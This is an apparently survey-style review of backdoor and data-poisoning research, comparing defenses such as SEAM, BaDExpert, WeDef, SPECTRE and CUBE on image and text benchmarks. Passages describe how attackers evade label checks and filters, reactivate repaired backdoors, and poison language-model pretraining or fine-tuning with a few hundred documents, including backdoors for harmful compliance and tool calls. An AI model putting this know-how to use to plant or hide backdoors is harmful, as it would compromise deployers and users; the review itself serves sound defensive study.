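With NT-ML, the attack success rate stayed below 10% in every test, while each of the five methods that Huo and Wolter compared it with failed against at least one attack. But clean accuracy fell by three points on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 the repaired model classified only 74% of triggered images correctly. NT-ML also needs the poisoned training set for its first stage, so it can't help someone who has only a finished model and a few clean examples.

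The column for fine-tuning seems to contradict the argument that training on correct labels changes little. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 3.6%. Zhu and colleagues used twice as much clean data but found a Fidelity of only 40% to 51% for two simple kinds of fine-tuning. The results may differ because the weights moved further in Huo and Wolter's test, as the seven-point drop in clean accuracy suggests. Fine-tuning can apparently damage a simple backdoor if it changes the weights enough, but it still left an ASR of 54% for the clean-label attack mentioned above.

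### Wrong labels that leave the backdoor intact

BaDExpert starts almost exactly as SEAM does, by fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean images with wrong labels, but gets the opposite result. Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues found that the model lost about 50 points of clean accuracy while its ASR hardly changed. They usually replaced each label with the next class, but random wrong labels had the same effect.

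Xie and colleagues attribute the difference from SEAM to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the model forgot much of its normal task but kept the backdoor. With the same wrong labels and a rate of 0.001, it lost both, as in SEAM's first step.

The calculation by Wang and colleagues about self-supervised features suggests why the model loses the normal task before the backdoor. In their linear example, the trigger favors the target class at least twice as strongly as the rest of the image must favor its true class. A small change in the weights can therefore make the model misclassify ordinary images without overcoming the trigger. The kernel argument also suggests this order, because training on clean images mainly changes the features the model uses for those images.

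SEAM's first step stops when clean accuracy is low, but low clean accuracy doesn't mean the backdoor is gone. If the learning rate is too small, a defender could complete both steps and end up with an accurate model that still has its backdoor. Zhu and colleagues saw the attack success rate fall slightly faster than clean accuracy, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the same is happening in their own model.

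Xie and colleagues take advantage of the surviving backdoor. They call the damaged copy a backdoor expert and use it to screen incoming images. If the original model and the expert agree on an image, the trigger is probably responsible, because the expert has forgotten much of the normal task. They also fine-tune another copy on correct labels, which tends to weaken the backdoor. If the original model predicts class $\tilde y$ for an image $x$, the basic rule is to reject the image when

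$$\frac{P_{\text{fine-tuned}}(\tilde y \mid x)}{P_{\text{expert}}(\tilde y \mid x)} \le \alpha$$

where each $P$ is the probability that a copy gives to that class. They set $\alpha$ so that the defense rejects about 1% of clean images, and in practice they use a slightly modified version of this ratio.

With this filter, an average of 5.1% of triggered images were both accepted and classified as the target class, and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Unlike Neural Cleanse, the filter worked against triggers that cover the whole image, with an ASR of 11.4% for the blended picture and 2.0% for WaNet. However, the defender has to run three models on every input, and the original model still has its backdoor.

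An attacker who knows about the filter can weaken it. DARCY's detector is safe only while it stays secret, but an attacker who supplied the backdoored model can build their own backdoor expert from it. They can then search for a new trigger that activates the backdoor in the original model but not in the expert. When Xie and colleagues tried this with several settings, the filter's average AUC, the detection measure also used for DARCY, fell to 87.0% for a model with a BadNets backdoor and 57.6% for one with a blended backdoor. The second figure is not much better than guessing. However, the new triggers changed the image more, which would make them easier for a person to notice.

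### Backdoors that return after a repair

A low ASR after a repair shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the model may retain some of what it learned about the trigger. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that SEAM disables a backdoor without removing every trace of it. The early layers, which change little, may still detect the trigger even though the later layers no longer connect it to the target class.

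They fine-tuned repaired models on 10,000 images, some of which contained the trigger, to see how easily the backdoor could return. The ASR rose to 89% or more when over 4% of the images contained the trigger. They regard this as unlikely in practice, because the attacker would have to tamper with the owner's data again.

The test doesn't show whether traces of the backdoor helped, because 400 triggered images might plant a backdoor in any model. Xie and colleagues needed only about 150 altered images among 50,000 to reach an ASR of 100% with BadNets, although they trained their models from scratch. A fair test would use the same images to fine-tune a model that never had a backdoor and measure whether it learns the trigger more slowly.

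*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) gives stronger reasons for concern. It finds that models that look safe after a repair because their ASR is very low can retain features of the backdoor, which an attacker can use to reactivate it. The paper proposes a "retuning attack" to measure how well a repaired model resists reactivation. It also describes a more practical attack that needs only queries to the repaired model. According to the paper, the problem is especially important when owners go on to fine-tune a repaired model for other tasks.

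## Poisoning that label checks miss

WeDef and related methods look for labels that don't fit their inputs. An attacker can avoid creating such labels, or can change labels in a way that distorts the model a defender would use to check them. Even an effective check usually misses some poisoned examples, and a small number may be enough for the attack to succeed.

### Correct labels on altered examples

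Suppose the attacker inserts the sentence about the 3D movie into 500 positive reviews instead of negative ones, without changing the labels. The weak classifier in the WeDef example is correct on 80% of reviews, so its predictions match the labels of 400 altered reviews and 7,600 of the 9,500 others. WeDef therefore keeps 8,000 reviews, of which 400 are altered, and the poison rate stays at 5%.

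In general, let $a$ be the share of altered examples on which the weak classifier agrees with the supplied label. The poison rate of the kept part is

$$E_{\text{same}} = \frac{E\,a}{(1-E)\cdot\text{Acc} + E\,a}$$

In a dirty-label attack, $a$ is the weak classifier's attack success rate (ASR), which is usually low. In a clean-label attack, $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on the altered examples. If the classifier's errors are evenly spread and the trigger doesn't change its predictions, $a$ equals Acc and the poison rate stays at $E$. WeDef's rule assumes that an altered example's content contradicts its label, which is false in a clean-label attack.

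The poison detector in WeDef's fourth step can't make up for this. The trigger sentence appears in 5% of the reviews WeDef kept and 5% of those it set aside, so it doesn't help tell the two groups apart. Jin and colleagues tested only attacks that change labels, so their good results don't extend to this case.

All 500 reviews that contain the trigger sentence are positive, compared with half of all reviews. This gives a z-score of about 22 on the measure that He and colleagues use, compared with about 20 for the dirty-label version. A method that looks for phrases tied to one label could therefore still find this trigger, even though a method that looks for wrong labels could not.

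Correct labels also make the attack harder. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Madry, 2019) found that a standard trigger was ineffective when added only to correctly labelled images. A model that can classify an image from its content gains little by learning the trigger. Turner and colleagues made the attack work by altering the images so that their content predicted the label less reliably.

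That might let WeDef detect some of the poison after all. If the altered reviews were so confusing that the weak classifier got only half of them right, WeDef would keep 250 of the 500, and the poison rate would fall to 3.2%, compared with 1.3% in the dirty-label example.

Some clean-label triggers also break WeDef's other assumption, that the trigger is unrelated to the task. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) describe an attack that needs only some representative examples of the target class. They report that its trigger contains features as persistent as those of the class itself, and conclude that any attempt to remove it would harm accuracy first. This is a strong claim because it includes defenses that don't exist yet.

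### Label-based defenses against clean-label attacks

Withholding labels has worked better than checking them. DBD and ASD, the two methods that train on partly unlabelled images, both kept the attack success rate below 1% in tests of clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10.

DBD did not succeed by finding wrong labels. Huang and colleagues plotted the features of altered images and found that they formed their own cluster when the network was trained with labels, even in a clean-label attack, but lay among other images of their true class when it was trained without labels. In a clean-label attack the true class is the target class, so these images look correctly labelled and DBD has no particular basis for treating their labels as unreliable.

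The likely protection is therefore the cropping and recoloring in the first stage, so DBD depends here on an assumption about triggers instead of labels. A trigger that survived those changes might get past the defense. It is less clear why the last stage, which trains the whole network on the trusted labels, doesn't learn the trigger.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) did much worse in *Wicked Oddities* (2024), which studies how an attacker's choice of examples affects clean-label attacks. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for ABL and CLP, a defense that prunes the trained network. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

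| Trigger | Which images the attacker altered | ABL | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Random | 84.3 / 16.6 | 93.6 / 13.1 |
| Patch | Selected with a pretrained model | 81.1 / 68.0 | 94.0 / 85.8 |
| Blended image | Random | 78.7 / 28.8 | 93.5 / 28.9 |
| Blended image | Selected with a pretrained model | 79.2 / 35.5 | 94.2 / 49.3 |

ABL is based on the assumption that a model learns poisoned examples unusually fast. An image with atypical content makes the model rely more on the trigger, which strengthens the backdoor, but the model may not learn that image any faster than an ordinary one. ABL itself probably caused the low clean accuracy, since accuracy with CLP stayed near 94% and Zhao and Wressnegger saw a similar drop with ABL.

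### Looking for something other than a wrong label

Clean-label attacks are the usual kind in computer security because an attacker can often add harmless-looking files or network traffic to a training set but rarely controls their labels. Severi and colleagues' defense assumes that the attacker can only add examples that really are harmless. All the poisoned examples must then be in the "harmless" class, so the defender can ignore examples in other classes.

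Their defense clusters the harmless examples using only the features that matter most to the classifier, because a trigger usually has to involve those features. It then scores the clusters over several rounds to isolate the suspicious ones. It reduced attack success by up to 90% at poison rates of up to 5%, and it works with both decision trees and neural networks.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses a side branch to absorb the backdoor during training, an approach closer to the honeypot of Tang and colleagues. It reports attack success rates of nearly 0% in most cases, even when half the data is poisoned. High poison rates suit this defense because the branch learns the backdoor faster when there is more poison.

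The paper calculates the poison rate of a clean-label attack as a percentage of the target class only. An attacker who alters half the trucks in CIFAR-10 therefore has a poison rate of 50%, although those images are 5% of the dataset. The same attack can look ten times larger or smaller in papers that calculate the rate differently.

### Wrong labels on unaltered images

A label-only attack puts no trigger in the training set, so methods that search for one there, including WeDef's poison detector, have nothing to find. Comparing labels with content should still work, as long as the attacker's labels haven't influenced the model that makes the comparison.

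The table shows how the success of Jha and colleagues' attack varies with the number of labels changed in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The trigger is a faint wave pattern over the whole image. ResNet-32, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 are image classifiers trained from scratch. The last column is for a vision transformer (ViT), a newer kind of network. Its owner downloaded it already trained on another dataset and trained only the final layer on the altered labels.

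| Labels changed | ASR, ResNet-32 | ASR, ResNet-18 | ASR, VGG-19 | ASR, pretrained ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (0.3%) | 12.4% | 13.1% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 54.9% | 32.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| 500 (1%) | 87.2% | 49.0% | 21.4% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 99.4% | 81.2% | 48.0% | 31.1% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 99.8% | 82.4% | 69.5% | 40.2% |

The attack's success depends heavily on which labels are changed. When Jha and colleagues chose 1,500 labels at random and changed them, the attack success rate was only 23.0%. The attack was also much weaker on the pretrained transformer, where the wrong labels could affect only the final layer, but it still worked on four in ten triggered images.

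Jha and colleagues tested three defenses that look for outliers in the poisoned model's features. With 1,000 changed labels, the ASR was 96.3% after a defense based on clustering, 98.4% after one that finds the main direction in which the examples vary, and 1.3% after SPECTRE. SPECTRE estimates what a class's typical examples look like, using statistics that a few outliers can't distort much, then deletes the examples that stand out. Jha and colleagues recommend it and note that it also stops attacks that alter the images.

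### The same test on different features

In an October 2026 preprint, Dey and Islam measured how much relying on a poisoned model weakens label checks. They changed 1,500 of the labels in CIFAR-10, or 3%. A ResNet-32 trained on the altered data classified 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer, and its clean accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

They then checked the labels with the neighbor test behind Deep k-NN. The score of image $i$ is the share of its $k$ nearest neighbors that have a different label:

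$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}\big[\tilde y_j \neq \tilde y_i\big]$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is the supplied label and $N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbors, with $k = 20$. The features used to compare images determine which ones count as neighbors. Dey and Islam changed only the features and kept the test and labels the same.

One set of features came from the poisoned ResNet-32, and another came from DINOv2, a public encoder trained on images without labels, which they used without further training. As a control, they trained a ResNet-32 on the correct labels. No defender could do this, but the comparison shows whether the fault lies with the network or with the labels it learned from.

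The table gives two measures of detection for an attack that makes dogs look like cats. AUROC is the AUC used earlier for DARCY, and random guessing scores 0.5. AUPRC depends more on whether the most suspicious images have wrong labels, and random guessing scores about 0.03 here.

| Source of the features | Neighbor test, AUROC | Neighbor test, AUPRC | Class-average test, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
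| ResNet-32 trained on the changed labels | 0.546 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, which never saw the labels | 0.967 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels | 0.995 | 0.86 | 1.0 |

The neighbor test was hardly better than guessing when it used the poisoned model's features, but it was excellent when it used features from the same network trained on correct labels. So the test failed because the poisoned network had already fitted the false labels, which moved the features of the mislabelled dogs towards those of the cats.

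The class-average test, which did best, compares an image with the average of each class. If $x$ stands for the features of the image, $y$ for its supplied label and $m_c$ for the average features of class $c$, the score is

$$\max_{c}\,\text{sim}(x, m_c) \;-\; \text{sim}(x, m_y)$$

where sim is a measure of similarity. The score is high when some other class fits the image better than its own label does. Since the averages themselves include mislabelled images, Dey and Islam compute them a second time without the 20% of each class farthest from the first average.

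Features from an independent encoder don't improve every defense. Activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups without comparing images with their labels, had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned model's features but 0.122 on DINOv2's. The method relies on a pattern that the poisoned model creates by learning the attack, which DINOv2 has not learned.

### What SPECTRE costs

SPECTRE bases the number of examples it deletes on the number that are poisoned, which a defender doesn't know. Dey and Islam set it to delete 20% of every class and got a result close to the one Jha and colleagues had reported. The table compares SPECTRE with the class-average test on DINOv2 features, with figures averaged over three training runs.

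| Attack | Defense | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The class-average test deletes about 6% of the data. To catch 90% of the wrong labels in the truck attack, it has to delete only 69 correctly labelled images, while SPECTRE has to delete 8,555. Removing the images with the highest loss, another common way to find wrong labels, would delete 14,382. Because the test uses an existing encoder, the whole procedure, including the final retraining, takes 1.08 times as long as training the classifier once. SPECTRE takes twice as long as training once because it first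 needs a model trained on the poisoned data.

The comparison is less one-sided when SPECTRE is given the class to search. In the dog attack, it then caught 83% of the wrong labels along with 1,739 correctly labelled images, while the class-average test caught 90% along with 2,082. A defender would not normally know which class to search, though.

### Why part of the attack survives

Dey and Islam tested two more pairs of classes, cars to trucks and cats to dogs. For these and for dogs to cats, the attack success rate after the audit was between 24.3% and 24.6%. A model trained on correct labels mistakes 6.1% of triggered dogs for cats, so about 18 points of the dogs-to-cats rate are due to the attack.

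To explain the difference between the pairs, they counted how many images of the first class would still match at least half of their neighbors if given the second label. No trucks did when labelled as deer, but 72 cars did when labelled as trucks, 82 cats when labelled as dogs, and 265 dogs when labelled as cats. The audit removed the attack completely for the truck-deer pair and left about a quarter of it for the others.

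The evidence for this rule is thin. CIFAR-10 has 29 ordered pairs of classes with a count of zero, and Dey and Islam tested only one of them. Among the other three pairs they tested, a higher count didn't mean a more successful attack. Computing the count also requires correct labels, so a defender can't use it to decide whether to trust a suspect dataset.

### When a better score gives a worse model

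Researchers often compare audits by their AUROC, without retraining a model on the remaining data. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC on the dog attack than the class-average test (0.959 against 0.951). But when Dey and Islam deleted the same number of images with each method and retrained, the attack success rate was 67.3% with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the class-average test.

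AUROC measures the whole ranking, while the defender deletes only the images at the top. AUPRC put these two methods in the right order, at 0.35 and 0.73, so part of the problem is the choice of measure. However, Dey and Islam also found cases in which a method with a higher AUPRC gave a slightly worse model. In one case the ASRs were 25.7% and 23.0%, but this difference could be due to chance because repeated runs varied by about as much.

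The class-average test did worst against an attacker who knew about it. When Dey and Islam let the attacker choose labels to evade this test, it caught 1.4% of them in the dog attack, while the cruder neighbor test caught 58.5%. However, switching to a test the attacker hadn't prepared for did not reliably help after retraining. One test caught 45.0% of the changed labels and another caught 28.4%, but the resulting attack success rates differed by only about two percentage points.

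Avoiding detection also weakened the attack. After deletion, the attack success rate was between 14% and 24%, and deletion had lowered it by only four or five points. Even without a defense, then, these attackers must have succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with 94.7% for an attacker who ignored the audit. They could choose which labels to change but could not redesign the attack around the audit. A more capable attacker might do better, so Dey and Islam treat their results as the best a defender could hope for.

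Dey and Islam's study has other serious limits. They used one dataset, one architecture, one poison rate and one trigger that worked. A second trigger reached an ASR of only 32.4%, far below the 99.9% of Jha and colleagues, probably because Dey and Islam put it in one corner of the image instead of all four. DINOv2's features sort CIFAR-10 images into the right classes 96.3% of the time, so the audit might do much worse on medical scans or satellite images. They also only deleted suspect images, and left relabelling or reweighting, which might work better, for later work.

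### Poisoned encoders and teachers

A defender who uses a pretrained model to check labels has to trust whoever trained it. WeDef relies on BERT for its refinement step and its poison detectors, and the XClass version also uses BERT to build the weak classifier. Dey and Islam's audit relies on DINOv2 in the same way.

This trust can be misplaced. Abbasi and colleagues describe BadEncoder, an attack in which someone publishes a compromised encoder and classifiers built on it inherit its backdoor. Training one's own encoder doesn't remove the risk, because attackers can also target self-supervised learning. Huang and colleagues cite three papers on such attacks but exclude the attacks from their study because, they say, these attackers control more than the training data. DBD's good results therefore don't show how well it would withstand an attack on its first stage.

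Neither source measures how a poisoned encoder affects a label check, but the effect can be predicted from WeDef's condition that the check lowers the poison rate only if the labeller's ASR is below its accuracy. Suppose the encoder already contains a backdoor for the sentence about the 3D movie. In the original dirty-label attack, a weak classifier built on that encoder would label all 500 altered reviews "positive", matching their false labels. WeDef would keep every altered review and set aside only clean ones, so the poison rate would rise.

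This can happen only if the encoder's backdoor and the poisoned training set use the same trigger. If the two attacks are unrelated, the encoder will process the altered reviews normally, although a classifier built on it could still inherit the encoder's backdoor. An encoder that malfunctions only in response to a trigger shouldn't affect an audit for label-only attacks, since the images in the training set don't contain one.

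Labels that come from another model carry a similar risk. Developers often train a small model, the student, on clean images labelled with the predicted probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Jha and colleagues first tried this with a teacher that had an ordinary backdoor. The teacher's ASR was 99.8%, but the student's was 0.2%, because its training images didn't contain the trigger. This may be why others had proposed such training as a defense. But when the attacker chose the probabilities deliberately, the student's ASR was 100%. It was still 99.0% after the probabilities were moved 80% of the way back to the correct labels, and fell to 25.3% when they were moved 90% of the way.

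### How few poisoned examples are enough

The strongest evidence that a small number of poisoned samples is enough comes from the pretraining of language models, which involves no class labels. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest received over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, received either half or double the usual amount. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

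The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell to about a twentieth while the effect stayed much the same. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

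Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this for a different kind of backdoor, which makes a model take harmful actions. At poison rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after all the later training. At 0.1%, it worked on 20.0% of prompts when the model had 32 attempts at each. The range that Souly and colleagues covered includes the 0.0005% rate, so a backdoor that is easy to plant in pretraining may be of little use to an attacker in the finished assistant. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

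Fine-tuning is closer to what someone training a classifier does. In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the assistant Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Results were similar for GPT-3.5-turbo.

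The number of poisoned examples an attack needs varies with the task. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor in the way a four-billion-parameter model calls software tools, and counted a run as successful if the ASR was at least 90%. In 161 runs, no attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where they made up nearly half the data. Attacks commonly succeeded from about 1,000. An attacker who needs 1,000 examples is easier to stop than one who needs 250, but adding clean data doesn't protect the defender in either case.

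None of these experiments trained a classifier, so it is uncertain how far the pattern extends to the classifiers that WeDef protects. If it does, label checks would set aside more clean examples for each poisoned one they remove as datasets grow. Suppose the attacker mislabels 500 reviews in a set of ten million rather than a set of 10,000. The weak classifier still misses 100 of them, but the defender sets aside two million clean reviews to remove the other 400. The poison detector would have trouble too, because only one in 5,000 of the reviews set aside contains the trigger sentence, so learning it would barely reduce the detector's errors.

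The number of poisoned examples doesn't by itself determine whether an attack will work. In WeDef's results, similar numbers of leftover poisoned articles gave ASRs of 4% and 89%. In *Wicked Oddities*, the choice of examples made a large difference in a clean-label attack on a face classifier. At a poison rate of 50%, the ASR was 29.3% when the attacker altered random photos and 62.1% when they chose the photos using a self-supervised model.

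## The cost in clean accuracy

Most inputs to a classifier never contain a trigger, so its users bear any loss of clean accuracy whether or not anyone attacks. Abbasi and colleagues write this loss as a difference:

$$\Delta\text{CA} = \text{CA}_{\text{post}} - \text{CA}_{\text{pre}}$$

CA is clean accuracy, measured before and after the attack or the defense. For a defense, the formula doesn't specify which model to use for the "before" figure, and papers use three different models.

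### Three baselines

- An undefended model trains on the poisoned data as supplied.
- A clean-only model trains on just the examples that the attacker left alone, which is what a perfect filter would keep.
- A never-attacked model trains on the full data from before the attack, which is roughly what perfect relabelling would restore.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues published figures that allow all three comparisons in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022). They poisoned 10% of the SST-2 training set with each of four triggers and trained BERT on it. Their own defense, CUBE, trains a model on the poisoned data, clusters the examples by the model's representations of them, keeps the largest cluster for each label and deletes the rest. The last three columns of the table give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

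| Trigger | Accuracy with CUBE | Against undefended | Against clean-only | Against never-attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 90.17% | −1.04 | −0.66 | −0.93 |
| Sentence | 90.28% | −0.88 | −0.05 | −0.82 |
| Syntactic | 91.32% | +0.55 | +0.71 | +0.22 |
| Style | 91.27% | +0.93 | +1.59 | +0.17 |
| Average | 90.76% | −0.11 | +0.40 | −0.34 |

On average, the same four models lose 0.1 points, gain 0.4 or lose 0.3. The apparent gain over a perfect filter is probably due to chance. The SST-2 test set has 1,821 snippets, so an accuracy of 91% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Many of the changes reported in papers are no larger than that.

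The choice of baseline matters more when the attack itself lowers accuracy. Dey and Islam's label-only attack lowered the undefended model's accuracy by about three points, so in the truck attack SPECTRE was still 1.4 points more accurate than that model after deleting a fifth of the images. In Jin and colleagues' figures for WeDef with XClass, the largest loss is 1.2 points compared with a clean-only model, but the loss in the same test is only 0.3 points compared with the undefended model.

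A poorly trained baseline can also make a defense's accuracy loss look small. On Tiny ImageNet, the undefended models of Pu and colleagues averaged 38.8% over five attacks, and Mellivora Capensis averaged 37.9% before its relabelling stage, a loss of 0.9 points. A similar network in *BackdoorBench* reached 57.8% after ordinary training on unpoisoned data. The two groups trained differently, so this comparison is only rough. But when Pu and colleagues fine-tuned their undefended models on 2,000 clean images, accuracy rose to 48.2%, so those models had evidently not finished learning.

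### Losing the hard examples

WeDef's first comparison sets aside every example the weak classifier gets wrong, including most of the hard ones. Jin and colleagues trained one final classifier only on the examples where the weak classifier agreed with the given label, and another after refinement and poison detection. The table shows the results with XClass and word triggers.

| Dataset | Clean-only accuracy | Agreeing examples: share kept | Agreeing examples: accuracy | Full WeDef: share kept | Full WeDef: accuracy |
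|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 84.6% | 79.5% | 81.7% | 76.9% | 83.9% |
| SST-2 | 91.7% | 78.8% | 87.6% | 83.3% | 90.4% |
| AG News | 94.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% | 78.4% | 93.1% |

On AG News, both training sets held almost the same number of articles and very few poisoned examples, yet accuracy differed by nearly seven points. With TwoSeeds, the difference was 12 points, again between sets of about the same size. The loss in accuracy therefore depends much more on which examples are missing than on how many.

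In the agreeing set, every supplied label matches the weak classifier's prediction. The set therefore contains no examples of the weak classifier's mistakes, and a model trained on it largely learns to copy the weak classifier. On AG News, XClass alone scored 82.8%, and the model trained on its agreeing set scored only 3.5 points higher. Refinement helps because it brings back articles whose supplied labels differ from XClass's predictions.

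Defenders can compare the final classifier with the model used to select its training data. If the classifier is hardly better, the filter has probably removed the difficult cases, even if it kept most of the data.

### Wrong pseudo-labels

Wrong pseudo-labels on clean examples also reduce accuracy, so relabelling is worthwhile only if the benefit of keeping more examples outweighs that loss, as it did in Mellivora Capensis.

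Clean accuracy does not measure damage to triggered inputs. A model that learned wrong pseudo-labels for altered dog images may no longer classify a triggered dog image as a truck, but it may classify it as a horse. *BackdoorBench* therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their original class. Robust accuracy and ASR add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to a third class.

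Across the defenses in the benchmark, this remainder was smallest on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), larger on German road signs (43), larger still on CIFAR-100, and largest on Tiny ImageNet (200). With more classes, there are more wrong labels a model can output once it no longer outputs the attacker's label. The pattern includes defenses that don't use pseudo-labels, so it can't show how much of the error comes from pseudo-labels.

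### Small classes

Average accuracy can hide a large loss in one class. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 film reviews belong to a third class, "mixed", and the weak classifier recognises only 40% of them. The first comparison then keeps 120. If the final classifier recognises 50% of mixed reviews instead of 80%, overall accuracy falls by 0.03 × 30, or 0.9 points. A paper could fairly call that a small loss, even though the classifier now misses half of the mixed reviews.

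CUBE has a related risk because it keeps only the largest cluster for each label. If a class naturally forms two groups, such as praise for comedies and praise for documentaries, CUBE could delete the smaller group.

There are few direct measurements of how much accuracy small classes lose. Jin, Cui and Pu and their colleagues report one accuracy for each dataset in their main results, and in datasets such as CIFAR-10 all classes are the same size. The clearest evidence is still the set of tweets on which Zhang and colleagues lost 15 to 42 points when their method confused the rarer class with the poison.

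*BackdoorBench* includes a tool that breaks errors down by class, but its published overview reports averages. One of these hints at errors concentrated in one class. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, the undefended model correctly classified 99% of held-out clean images at a 5% poison rate and 92% at 10%. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so at 10% the attacker has altered every training image in the target class. If the whole drop fell on that class, the model would have misclassified about 70% of its clean images. *BackdoorBench* gives a more general explanation, that the model fits clean data less closely, and doesn't report which classes the errors were in.

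### Unlearning the wrong images

A defense that trains against suspect examples does more harm when those examples are clean. *BackdoorBench* examined the 500 images that Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) isolated under the same clean-label attack. At a poison rate of 10%, all 500 were poisoned. At 5%, none were, so ABL could not remove the backdoor, and its last stage trained the model against 500 correct labels.

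Pu and colleagues reran three methods that unlearn suspect images. On CIFAR-10, their undefended models averaged 87.1% clean accuracy over five attacks. Accuracy was 82.2% with ABL and 70.2% with SCAnFT, which unlearns images that an existing detector has flagged. It was 40.1% with D-BR, which unlearns images whose internal representations change a lot when the images are rotated or distorted.

All three used the same unlearning rate, so the choice of images probably explains much of the difference, although Pu and colleagues don't report how many of the suspects were clean. They were also testing rivals to their own method, and their settings may not have suited D-BR, which fell to 4.9% on Tiny ImageNet.

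### OpenBackdoor: defenses for text

Researchers choose the models, triggers and settings for their own papers, so it is useful to compare methods under the same conditions. For text, Cui and colleagues built OpenBackdoor, a toolkit that runs 12 attacks and five defenses in a single pipeline. They tested training-time defenses on BERT with a 10% poison rate. The attacker chose examples to poison at random from all classes, so some of them already had the target label.

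The table gives averages over the four triggers on SST-2. BKI searches for words that strongly affect the model's output. STRIP and RAP look for texts whose predictions change unusually little when the text is altered. STRIP, RAP and ONION normally screen inputs to a finished model, but Cui and colleagues adapted them to filter training data.

| Defense | Accuracy on never-poisoned data | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
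|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| ONION | 91.7% | 88.4% | 63.1% |
| BKI | 91.2% | 89.8% | 54.9% |
| STRIP | 87.8% | 89.8% | 75.1% |
| RAP | 91.9% | 88.0% | 74.1% |
| CUBE | 90.7% | 90.8% | 27.0% |
| Perfect filter | Not applicable | 90.4% | 22.3% |

Apart from CUBE, the defenses lost one to three points of accuracy and still let more than half of the attacks through. Defenses that lost more accuracy did not provide more protection. CUBE's average ASR was within five points of a perfect filter's, but its ASR for syntactic triggers was 45.6%, against 32.5% for the perfect filter. Cui and colleagues also designed CUBE, so their benchmark is independent only for the other defenses. It does not include WeDef or DARCY.

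Reported losses in clean accuracy also vary between research groups. With word triggers on SST-2, Jin and colleagues found that ONION in its normal role reduced clean accuracy by about seven points, while Cui and colleagues found a loss of 4.5. The number of words ONION deletes depends on its threshold, so neither figure can be assumed to hold in another setup.

### BackdoorBench: defenses for images

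The first edition of *BackdoorBench*, in 2022, tested eight attacks against nine defenses. The extended edition of July 2024 has code for 20 attacks and 32 defenses and reports results for 11,492 attack-defense pairings. These cover four image datasets, four network architectures and poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. The defenses include ABL, DBD and Neural Cleanse.

With a ResNet-18 variant at a poison rate of 5%, most defenses kept clean accuracy close to that of the undefended model. Results were worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images, so *BackdoorBench* recommends testing defenses on larger datasets.

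To rank defenses, the benchmark uses a combined score, the defense effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + d_{\text{ASR}} - d_{\text{acc}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{ASR}}$ is the drop in ASR and $d_{\text{acc}}$ the drop in clean accuracy, both relative to the undefended model. If either rises, its drop counts as zero. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

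The score can be misleading. Suppose a defense makes a CIFAR-10 model give every image the same label, one other than the target class, so that accuracy falls from 94% to 10% and ASR from 100% to zero. The score is (1 + 1 − 0.84) / 2, or 0.58, which is higher than the score for doing nothing. An equally useless model would score 0.71 on Tiny ImageNet, because ordinary training reaches only about 58% accuracy there and the model has less to lose. This makes the low scores on Tiny ImageNet more worrying.

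Later comparisons come mostly from papers that propose a rival defense, such as Zhao and Wressnegger's 2025 paper, which reran ABL. These papers can show that a result is fragile, but researchers proposing a rival have little reason to tune a competitor carefully. When Pu and colleagues reran ABL on CIFAR-10, its average ASR was 28.7%, compared with 7.7% in its original paper.

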